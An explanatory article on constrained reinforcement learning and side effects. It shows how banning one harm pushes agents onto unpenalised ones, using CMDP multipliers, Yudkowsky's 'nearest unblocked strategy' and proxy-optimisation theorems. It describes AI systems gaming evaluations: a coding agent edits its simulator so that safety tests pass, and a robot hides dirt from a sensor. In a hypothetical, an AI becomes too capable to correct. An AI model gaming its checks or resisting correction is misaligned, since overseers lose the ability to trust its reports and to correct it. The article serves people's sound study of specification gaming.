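# How reinforcement learning agents shift to uncounted harms when one cost is constrained

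## How a cost enters reinforcement learning and what it leaves uncounted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. This cycle repeats until the episode ends, for example when the agent reaches its goal or time runs out. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode.

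A reward covers only what its designer put into it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Damage that an agent does to the rest of its environment while pursuing its goal is called a negative side effect. An objective that counts one aspect of a large environment gives all the others zero value, so the agent may wreck any of them for a tiny gain at the task.

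The obvious remedy is to add a cost for breaking the vase. Amodei and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that a room may hold many kinds of "vase", including electrical sockets and walls, and that a designer may be unable to find and penalise every one. An incomplete list can also shift the damage. The robot still earns the same reward for moving the box, so if the easiest way around the vase runs over something that has no cost attached, the robot will damage that instead, and the new damage may be worse than the old.

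### Costs, limits and multipliers

A cost signal is a number, separate from the reward, that measures one unwanted effect or the use of one resource at each step. In its simplest form, it is 1 at steps where the unwanted effect occurs and 0 otherwise. An input is anything the agent uses up or damages while earning reward. An input is counted if some cost signal measures it and uncounted otherwise.

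The standard framework for costs is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the current state and action alone fix the odds of what comes next.) Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and Cₖ(π) for the expected total of the k-th cost over an episode. The designer sets a limit dₖ for each of the K costs on the list. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ, for k = 1, …, K.

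To train an agent on this problem, programmers commonly fold the costs back into the reward. They give each cost a weight λₖ, zero or more, and form the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − Σₖ λₖ (Cₖ(π) − dₖ).

The weights are the Lagrange multipliers. While they hold still, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a new reward at each step, r − Σₖ λₖcₖ, where r is the old reward and cₖ is the k-th cost at that step. But they do not hold still for long. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, who trained game characters under several constraints at once, describe the usual rule for moving them:

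λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η (Cₖ(π) − dₖ)),

where η is a small step size. A cost above its limit pushes its multiplier up. A cost below its limit lets the multiplier fall, though never past zero, and the agent can then attend to the reward and to the other costs.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the rule with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets a permanent fine at the start, so reckless driving can still be profitable if trips pay well enough. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets that rate.

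At the optimum, the multiplier is the shadow price of the limit, meaning the extra return the agent could earn if the designer loosened that limit by one unit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives an example from electricity in which the objective is in dollars and the limit in kilowatts, so the multiplier is in dollars per kilowatt. This interpretation holds only for small changes, since a large one can cause other limits to constrain the agent.

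*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a factory where an agent decides each day how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy. Dirty energy costs 2 per unit of output and emits 3.0 tons of carbon dioxide. Clean energy costs 5 and emits 0.5 tons. The designers set a carbon budget of 31.35, which is 30% of what the best unconstrained policy emits. They discount later emissions, as they do later profits. An agent trained without the budget earned 257.8 and emitted 99.08. With a multiplier that started at zero and rose under the rule above, the agent earned 178.4 and emitted 28.44, which is within the budget. The multiplier settled at about 1.40, while the exact value is 1.20.

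The multiplier on carbon is 1.20 because moving one unit of output from dirty to clean energy costs 3 more and saves 2.5 tons, and 3 divided by 2.5 is 1.20. It is therefore the extra cost per ton of the agent's cheapest way to avoid emitting carbon. It doesn't reflect how much damage a ton of carbon does, which enters only through the budget that the designers chose. It also doesn't reflect what else clean energy might use up, such as land or metals, because the factory model's only cost signal counts carbon.

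An input that appears in no cost has no term in the Lagrangian, which amounts to a multiplier of zero. A constrained input can also have a multiplier of zero. As Lee explains, this happens when the agent stays comfortably within the limit, so that loosening it a little would gain nothing. If the agent later starts to overuse the constrained input, the update rule raises the multiplier, but training does not respond to overuse of the unconstrained input, however extreme.

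Designers may leave a harm uncounted on purpose. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei built a set of simulated robot tasks in which the designer decides, for each kind of object, whether touching it has a cost. In one task, a robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas, but hitting the single vase in the scene has no cost. In another, a robot must push a box past hazards, and hitting a pillar has no cost. Safety-Gymnasium, a software library that includes these tasks, controls whether a vase counts with a single setting. In the code in its *Task Example*, the first level has one vase with "is_constrained" set to false, and the second has ten vases with it set to true. The first-level cost table in the library's *Goal* lists "nothing" beside the vase. The robot's sensors detect vases at both levels, but contact with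 them counts as a cost only at the second.

Critics object that constrained training moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the costs, because someone still has to write the costs. A handwritten list of costs may leave out some unsafe behaviour, just as a reward may. Ray and colleagues replied that constraints and learning from people go together. Methods that learn a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost, and a learned cost such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from one task to the next, while a reward for assembling widgets would not. This is a fair answer to the complaint that costs are laborious to write, but it helps less with a harm that none of the human judges has seen or thought of, because that harm would still have a weight of zero in training.

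### Penalties, limits and bans

Designers can attach a price in several ways, and the choice affects what the agent does next.

A fixed penalty is the simplest way to include a cost. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that it is the Lagrangian method with the step size η set to zero, so the multiplier keeps its starting value. The designer chooses a rate of exchange between reward and cost, and learns only after training what level of cost it produces. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a one may stop it from learning the task. Ramirez and colleagues give an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which a neural network had to work with half of its parameters removed. Finding the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a method that adjusts the penalty during training can do so in one. They also argue that a penalty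 makes it harder to hold people accountable, because lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning, whereas relaxing a limit requires changing a stated number that others can check.

Sometimes no fixed penalty can replace a limit on a cost. For example, if we want the x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below one half, the answer is π/6. If we replace the limit with a penalty and minimize cos x + c sin x instead, no value of c gives that answer. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is zero and the cosine is at its largest. At c = 1, the two ends tie.

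Under a limit on expected cost, an agent in a CMDP can reach such in-between points because it may randomise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that with K costs, some optimal policy mixes at most K + 1 deterministic policies. In the exact solution to the factory problem, for example, the agent chooses between dirty and clean energy at random in one state, with set probabilities. If some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit, there are also multipliers for which the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value.

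Such a limit applies to the average, so individual episodes can still exceed it. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, distinguish it from a limit on the probability of going over budget and from a rule that no episode may ever do so. An electric car that must not run flat before it reaches a charger needs the last kind. They prove that this rule corresponds to an infinite penalty on any episode that exceeds the budget. Under it, the agent generally has to track the cost it has already accumulated, because an action that is harmless early in an episode can be forbidden later.

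All three devices act only on the listed cost. Even a ban, the strictest of them, places no limit on unlisted inputs.

### An invented example: four routes for a delivery

In an invented example, a robot delivers parcels inside a house. It earns 10 points for each delivery, minus one point for every minute the delivery takes. Four routes lead to the door, and three of them cause damage every time. The owner values the harm in the same points as the reward, and the last column of the table subtracts it from what the robot earns.

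| Route | Minutes | Agent's reward | Harm to the owner | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the vases | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Over the carpet | 3 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Through the flower bed | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| By the corridor | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With no costs on the list, the agent runs past the vases, which earns it 8 points and is worth 2 to the owner. The owner finds broken vases and bans that route. The agent's best remaining route is over the carpet, which earns it 7 points but is worth −1 to the owner. The ban has stopped the vases from breaking, as intended, but left the owner worse off. AI safety researchers call an option like the carpet the nearest unblocked strategy. A second ban, on the carpet, sends the agent through the flower bed, which is worth 1 to the owner. The agent takes the corridor, worth 3 to the owner, only after a third ban.

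Much of the harm here comes from the order of the bans. If the owner had banned the carpet and the flower bed first, nothing would have changed at first, because the agent used neither. Banning the vases would then have sent the agent straight to the corridor, and the owner would have gone from 2 to 3 without a loss in between. But an owner who reacts to visible damage starts with the vases, because they are broken and the carpet is untouched.

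Suppose the owner instead allows a 20% chance of breaking the vases on each delivery. The agent's best policy is to run past the vases one time in five and over the carpet the other four. Its expected reward is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.2. One more percentage point of vase-breaking would earn it 0.01 more, so the multiplier is 1 point per unit of probability. The owner gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4, which is better than under the full ban but worse than with no rule.

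The multiplier of 1 again equals the one point that the agent gives up by taking the carpet, the alternative that loses it the fewest points. The vases are worth 6 to the owner, so reading the multiplier as a measure of the harm would understate it by a factor of six.

The update rule reaches this multiplier by moving back and forth around it. When the multiplier is below 1, the agent always goes past the vases. Its cost of 1 exceeds the limit by 0.8, so the multiplier rises by 0.8η each round. When the multiplier is above 1, the agent always takes the carpet. Its cost is then 0.2 under the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.2η each round. The multiplier therefore hovers around 1, with about four rounds on the carpet for each round past the vases. No fixed penalty would produce that split, because a penalty of 0.9 sends every delivery past the vases and one of 1.1 sends every delivery over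 the carpet.

Fixed penalties also have to be reset whenever a new one is added, because the new penalty can make an old one too small. Suppose the owner sets a penalty of 1.5 for the vases. The vase route now scores 6.5, so the agent moves to the carpet route, which scores 7. The owner notices and sets a penalty of 2 for the carpet, which lowers that route's score to 5. The agent then returns to the vase route, which still scores 6.5, because the flower bed route scores only 6. The penalty of 1.5 was large enough when the alternative to the vases was the carpet, but it is too small now that the alternative is the flower bed. To make the agent take the corridor, the owner must set penalties of more than 5 for the vases, more than 4 for the carpet and more than 3 for the flower bed.

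Limits do this resetting automatically. If the owner keeps the 20% limit on the vases and adds a ban on the carpet, the agent mixes the vases with the flower bed and earns 6.4, and the multiplier on the vases rises from 1 to 2. However, limits cannot add the flower bed to the list.

### When a harm has moved

Any real experiment needs to measure the cross-effect, which is the change in an uncounted harm when a designer penalizes or limits another harm, compared with the same agent trained without that penalty or limit. When the owner bans the vase route, carpet crossings rise from 0 to 1 per delivery, so the cross-effect is one crossing, or 8 points of harm. Under the 20% limit, the cross-effect is 0.8 crossings, or 6.4 points. That limit also reduces harm to the vases by 4.8 points and the agent's own reward by 0.8. Together, the three changes lower the owner's total from 2 to −0.4.

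Two inputs are substitutes if raising the price of one increases use of the other. The carpet is a substitute for the vases. The flower bed becomes one only once the carpet is also off limits, because a ban on the vases alone leaves the flower bed untouched. Whether two harms are substitutes therefore depends on which other harms are constrained.

Two inputs are complements if putting a price on one lowers use of the other. In the example, the robot might also scratch a table whenever it squeezes past the vases. Banning the vase route would end the scratches too, even though nobody counts them, because the same movement causes both kinds of damage. An uncounted harm can therefore fall along with the counted one. The mathematics of the CMDP doesn't determine in advance whether it will rise or fall, because that depends on the layout of the house.

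Suppose every route also starts at the same narrow doorway, and the robot scrapes the frame once per delivery, both before and after the ban on the vases. An inspector who visits after the ban will find a worn carpet and a scraped frame, neither of which is counted as a cost, but only the carpet is evidence of a shift. The ban's cross-effect on the frame is zero because the rate of scraping did not change. The owner may well want to assign a cost to the scraping too, but the ban did not cause it. Similarly, when the simulated robot's cost includes hazards but not the vase, the number of times it hits the vase is not enough to show a shift. That number has to be compared with the number for an agent trained in the same scenes with no cost on the hazards.

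Even that comparison can mislead, because a constrained agent may do less. Ray and colleagues trained one widely used algorithm with and without a limit on costs across 18 of their environments. The constrained version earned on average about a quarter of the unconstrained version's return. A robot that reaches far fewer goals may also pass the vase far less often, so its total collisions could fall while its collisions per goal rose.

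## Why theory predicts that the harm will move

In the delivery example, the robot moved from the vases to the carpet because the invented numbers made the carpet its next-best route. Two pieces of theory give more general reasons to expect something similar. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes an informal argument about patching an AI's goal in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the former explanatory website Arbital. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a robot's goal includes only part of what its owner cares about. Their predictions differ because the robot in the model may already have done all the damage it can before anyone adds a penalty.

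### Patching a goal

Yudkowsky imagines programmers who build an AI to make people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and penalise this by 100 points. When the AI gets slightly smarter, it turns to cocaine. They penalise all the prohibited drugs, and it plans to research a new one. They penalise any forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans first to build a separate machine for the job and then to pay humans to do it. After they also block an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

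Each penalty in this story prevents the plan it targets, but the programmers still fail because the AI keeps gaining options. After a patch, the AI may behave harmlessly with its current options, then choose something very like the banned plan once it has more. Three bans were enough for the delivery robot because all four of its routes were available from the start. Yudkowsky's programmers check each patch before the AI's options expand, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch was sufficient.

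The argument depends on three conditions. First, the AI chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever favoured the blocked option also favours similar options. If heroin ranks high because it produces happiness, other chemicals that produce happiness in the same way will also rank high. Second, the domain has too many possibilities for the programmers to be sure they have described all the similar options. Third, the programmers have no exact specification of what they value in that domain.

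The second precondition fails in tic-tac-toe. Suppose a program's goal penalises playing in the centre. A programmer can check all eight other squares and find that none is a near-copy of the centre, which lies on four winning lines, while each corner lies on three and each side square on two. Banning the centre therefore removes the behaviour without leaving a close substitute.

Chess is too complicated for that kind of check, but it doesn't meet the third precondition. Although nobody can list all the good moves, a programmer can state exactly which final positions count as a win, and so never has to patch the program's definition of winning. Yudkowsky adds that a weak early chess program might still have shown the problem. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, a ban on that move might well have led it to move the queen to the left edge for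 the same reason.

In richer domains, people tend to underestimate how much a short instruction leaves out. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. An agent that already had the full human concept of "low-value" would need only one instruction to avoid low-value solutions, but Yudkowsky expects that a few patches, or a set of labelled examples, would fail to convey that concept. As evidence that the pattern occurs in practice, he points out that when a profitable practice becomes illegal, people very often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the law. He concludes that designers should restrict an AI to categories they have approved, instead of allowing everything they have not yet forbidden.

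### How much would a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this argument. They grant that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after spotting it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their example, a coding agent runs a power grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

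In their model, the designer fixes a reward function before the agent learns about its environment, and a very capable agent then finds the policy that maximises it. They ask how many bits of information about the designer's real preferences the reward must contain if the result is to be safe. The answer is at least

(1/p) × D,

where p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one given outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far the required level of safety exceeds what the agent would reach by maximising an arbitrary reward. The factor 1/p appears because the agent can't reach most of the outcomes that a designer might mark as safe. The designer has to describe roughly 1/p of them before one turns out to be attainable.

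The bound depends on how many bits it takes to pick out some safe outcome, which is a small number unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that 1% are safe, that the designer wants a safe outcome at least half the time, and that p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, but specifying one particular outcome can take far more bits than picking out any safe one.

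The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so an agent that learned that heroin was bad would learn nothing about cocaine. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within known clusters of outcomes but not at all between them. They argue that the bound can stay just as large. But both versions restrict by assumption how well a learner can generalise from the listed harms to the unlisted ones, which is much of what is in dispute.

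### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky's reasoning in a comment on Arbital but drew a different lesson. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise X while excluding some bad solutions with an improvised penalty, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He argued that people who want something they can't define explicitly need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition at all, and that a penalty is just another improvised stand-in for what they want. Christiano tends to say that the problems Yudkowsky calls serious won't be serious, since any design that suffers from them would probably be unworkable for many other reasons.

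Yudkowsky replied that he had trouble finding a proposition on which he and Christiano disagreed. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether the advanced AIs that matter will choose actions by their consequences, or maximise anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky thought these AIs would. He took Christiano to think they wouldn't, because of designs such as approval-directed agents, which choose the actions a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these agents would also turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the design in detail.

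They therefore disagree about which systems people will build, but neither expects a growing list of penalties to make a powerful maximiser safe. Rohin Shah takes a position close to Christiano's in a discussion under his Alignment Newsletter. He doubts that maximising expected utility in the real world is a good model of AI systems by default. These doubts apply less to the agents in this field's experiments, because researchers routinely train them on constrained Markov decision processes, which are close in form to the design that Christiano dismissed. Those agents satisfy the first precondition, at least roughly. Whether they satisfy the second depends on how many options their environment contains.

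### A robot that knows part of the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replace the story with a model in which they can prove what happens. The state of the world consists of L attributes, s₁ to s_L. The owner wants more of each, so the owner's utility U(s), which is the true objective, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. In this model, a side effect is a drop in some attribute, such as the number of intact vases.

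The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those J. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box that changes the world step by step until the proxy utility is as high as possible.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the state of the world settles down under this process, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose the world has settled with some unmentioned attribute still above its floor. The robot could lower that attribute slightly, which would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the resource. It could then raise the proxy by spending the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had finished.

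The same argument holds if the designer adds limits. A robot that must keep some attributes at their present level can still deplete any attribute that has neither a reward nor a limit.

Reaching a floor isn't always a disaster, so Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the owner's loss has no bound. It requires that, for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint (ignoring the floors) and give the owner at least u form a compact set. In ordinary space, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its own boundary. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse for the owner than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, optimisation eventually takes the owner's utility down to u or below, provided that the floor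 of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

Diminishing returns are the main way to meet the compactness condition. The condition holds if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, if raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource per unit, and if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

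In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives a two-attribute example that shows why the floor matters. The owner cares about happiness x and beauty y, with utility x + y, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The robot maximises happiness alone. If beauty has a floor of zero, happiness and the owner's utility both reach about 4.25. An owner who started with 3 of each is worse off, but one who started with 2 of each is slightly better off, because the floor stopped the robot from reducing beauty further. If the floor is −10 instead, happiness rises only to 4.32, but utility drops to −5.7. The robot gives up ten more units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because beauty has no weight in its goal. With a floor of −100, utility drops to −95.7.

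Compactness can also fail, and then a partial goal may do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the owner's utility is x + 2y and the robot maximises y. Each time the robot gives up a unit of x, it can add a unit of y, which is worth twice as much to the owner, so the owner's utility rises for as long as the robot continues.

Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee a loss unless the floor is low, as the example of the owner who started with 2 of each shows. He also considers it too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although pursuing a partial goal can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that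 attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that the robot eventually leaves the owner worse off than at the start.

An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the model, objected that it relies heavily on the assumption that C rises with every attribute. This assumption guarantees that the robot can always gain by sacrificing something, but some real inputs don't fit it. A delivery robot might save time by never cleaning its camera, but it would then bump into things and deliver fewer parcels, which would lower its reward. It will therefore keep the camera clean even if no cost signal counts dirt. Theorem 1 applies only to attributes whose decline frees something the robot can use.

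### Four attributes and one reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. When the proxy covers any two of the attributes, utility rises, levels off and then falls.

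The following arithmetic uses their functions but is not in their paper. Let every attribute start at 4.5, with a floor of zero because lowering an attribute below zero would increase its square. The owner's utility is then 18, and the squares add up to 81, which leaves some slack. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The robot earns reward only for ad revenue, and the designer can add limits that hold other attributes at 4.5.

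| Other attributes held at 4.5 | Final ad revenue | Each unprotected attribute | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One | 8.93 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Two | 7.71 | 0 | 16.7 |
| All three | 6.26 | none left | 19.8 |

With two attributes held, for example, their squares use up 40.5 of the 100, leaving 59.5 for ad revenue. The square root of 59.5 is 7.71, and adding the two held attributes gives a total of 16.7. Every incomplete list leaves the owner worse off than having no robot, which gives 18, and only the complete list is an improvement.

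Neth's condition explains why. If any attribute is at zero, the other three can add up to at most 17.3, at 5.77 each. So no goal that lets an attribute fall to zero can match the owner's starting utility of 18, whatever else it rewards. This result depends on the owner starting from a good position. If every attribute started at 4, for a utility of 16, the robot with two limits would raise utility slightly, to 16.2. If they started at 2, for a utility of 8, even the robot with no limits would raise it to 10.

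### Running everything down versus moving the harm

Each extra limit in the table helps the owner, whereas the first ban in the delivery example made things worse. No harm moves in the table, because community well-being ends at zero whether or not the designer protects diversity. The cross-effect of the new limit on well-being is therefore zero. A robot that optimises fully in this model runs down every unprotected attribute at once, so when one becomes off limits, it has no other attribute left to switch to.

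Harm moves only if the agent had left some uncounted input alone until the new constraint made it worth using. Suppose the recommendation system needs an ad revenue of 7, gains nothing from going higher, and draws on engagement quality first because that is easiest. Ad revenue of 7 uses 49 of the 100, and diversity and well-being at 4.5 each use another 40.5. Engagement quality must then fall to 3.24, and the owner's utility is 19.2. If the designer protects engagement quality, the system takes the same amount from diversity, which falls to 3.24. Protecting both moves the loss to well-being. The loss disappears only when the designer protects all three, and ad revenue then cannot exceed 6.26.

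This modified system shifts harm just as Amodei and colleagues feared the box-moving robot would. Yet the owner has 19.2 both before and after each of the first two limits, compared with 18 without any system. Harm can therefore move without leaving the owner worse off, so an experiment has to measure both the shift in harm and the owner's outcome.

The model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) falls between these two cases. It builds on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. Wang and Huang's agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, but its evaluation covers only some of them. Training has given the agent some of the designer's goals, so it puts some weight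 on the uncovered dimensions, though less than it should. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would want, and typically puts in less. This result is milder than Theorem 1 because the agent may neglect a dimension without abandoning it.

In Wang and Huang's model, adding dimensions to the evaluation can also move harm to those still left out. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort among four equally valuable dimensions, and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation drives half of the agent's behaviour and the designer's real goals drive the other half, and the evaluation gives each covered dimension its true weight. The ideal is 25 units of effort on each dimension. If the evaluation covers one dimension, each uncovered one gets 14.3 units. Covering a second lowers the remaining two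 to 10 each, and covering a third lowers the last to 7.7. Total quality still rises slightly, from 18.9 to 19.0 and then to 19.4, out of a possible 20. The pattern can reverse if the designer scales down the old weights to make room for new ones.

Links between tasks can weaken the effect. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a covered dimension can also improve an uncovered one, for example when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. But they argue that neglect persists as long as some uncovered dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the covered ones.

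They also expect lists to become less complete as agents gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If each tool adds one dimension of quality and each pair adds another, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 20 tools give 210. If the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, designers will cover a shrinking share of these dimensions. This relies on a fixed fraction of all pairs interacting in ways that need a separate check, but many real tools may rarely affect one another.

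### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The simpler one is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain for the owner, because nothing else has changed. The last row of the table shows this case for the four-attribute example, with a utility of 19.8.

This remedy is difficult because the robot must hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this and note that early work on impact penalties tries to avoid the problem by limiting overall change to the world. Another reviewer for NeurIPS argued that holding everything constant would often be undesirable even if it were easy. For example, if a nearby tree is growing and its height is an unlisted attribute, the robot has to keep cutting it back. The remedy therefore suits a world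 where the robot is the only source of change.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, the owner checks the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could destroy a huge amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before the first check. The safest choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only when it needs the resource for something the proxy mentions.

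An efficient robot that earns reward for ad revenue first uses up the slack, which raises ad revenue from 4.5 to 6.26 without changing the other attributes. The owner's utility rises from 18 to 19.8. After that, the robot can raise ad revenue further only by lowering the other three attributes. If it lowers them equally, utility falls back below 18 when ad revenue passes about 8.3, and ends at 10, a loss of almost half, if the owner never checks. An owner who checks in time keeps most of the gain. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, that a reward function containing very little information can still be useful if the designer sufficiently limits how hard the agent optimises it.

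For the choice of each new proxy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the example this equals 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. If the proxy covers the J most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises the owner's utility, as long as the world stays close to its state at the last update. So the owner must update the proxy before the robot has changed the world too much, and the robot must not interfere with the update.

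Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. The owner rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes while the robot holds everything else constant, and they repeat this with a new pair each time. Suppose ad revenue starts at 6.26 and the other three attributes start at 4.5 each. The first trade brings ad revenue and engagement quality to 5.45 each. Two more trades, with diversity and then with well-being, bring all four attributes to 5 and utility to 20.

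But the owner has to know the sensitivity of every attribute, and therefore the true utility function, to choose those pairs. The same reviewer pointed out that an owner who knew this function could simply give it to the robot. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because some of what they care about is hard or impossible to measure. He suggests stopping the robot when things start getting worse, building a better proxy and trying again. The owner then needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that is hard to tell when damage appears late or when something other than the robot may have caused it.

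## A cleaning gridworld in which the list of exploits was complete

Yudkowsky makes an exception to his argument against patches for worlds small enough to search completely, such as the tic-tac-toe board in his Arbital article. Osei (2026) built a world of about that size in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning robot there can fool a dirt sensor in two ways, and it incurs a cost for either one. Osei's list of costs is complete, meaning that it covers every way of gaining proxy reward without serving the true objective, and the proof takes only a few lines. The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof, because some of the published figures conflict and the two agents differed in more than the cost.

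### The grid and the sensor

Amodei and colleagues imagined an office robot that earns reward when there are no messes, so it covers them with something it can't see through. Osei's CleaningGridWorld turns this into an experiment. The world is a grid of 25 cells, of which four hold dirt, one holds a disposal bin and 20 are empty. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum or cover. Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the robot's cell or, at the bin, drops off what the robot is carrying, which is at most one unit of dirt. Covering puts a rug over the dirt. An episode lasts 40 steps.

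The sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered, so it reads 20 at the start and 24 at most. The proxy reward is the change in this reading at each step. The true objective is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin. A delivery earns no proxy reward, because the reading already went up when the robot lifted the dirt off the floor.

Osei first ran two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and ended with a sensor reading of 24.0 and no deliveries. The other carried dirt to the bin and averaged 3.6 deliveries, with nearly the same sensor reading, 23.9.

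For the trained robots, Osei used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Rewards count for 5% less with each step of delay. The cost signal is 1 whenever the robot covers dirt, plus 1 at the last step if the robot is still carrying dirt. With a fixed multiplier of λ = 2.0, the reward in training is

change in reading − 2 × cost + shaping.

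Shaping speeds up learning by giving the robot a small extra reward for getting closer to the next target. Osei relies on a well-known theorem that shaping of this form never changes which policy is best, and concludes that it can't introduce an exploit. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that, in tasks that end, the quantity used to compute the shaping reward must be zero in every final state. Osei uses the negative of the distance to the next target, which isn't zero if dirt remains at step 40. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, although the shaping gives the robot no new way to raise the sensor reading.

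### Three fates and an identity

In the proof, Osei tracks each unit of dirt to the end of the episode. The robot may have covered it, delivered it, or abandoned it, which Osei defines as picking it up without delivering it. A unit the robot never touches adds nothing to any total.

| Fate of one unit | Gain in reading | Deliveries | Cost | Reward with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
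| Delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abandoned | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column leaves out shaping and discounting.) In every row, the gain in the reading equals deliveries plus cost. Adding up the four units gives

proxy = true + cost

for any policy and any episode. The cost signal therefore measures exactly how far the sensor overstates the robot's work.

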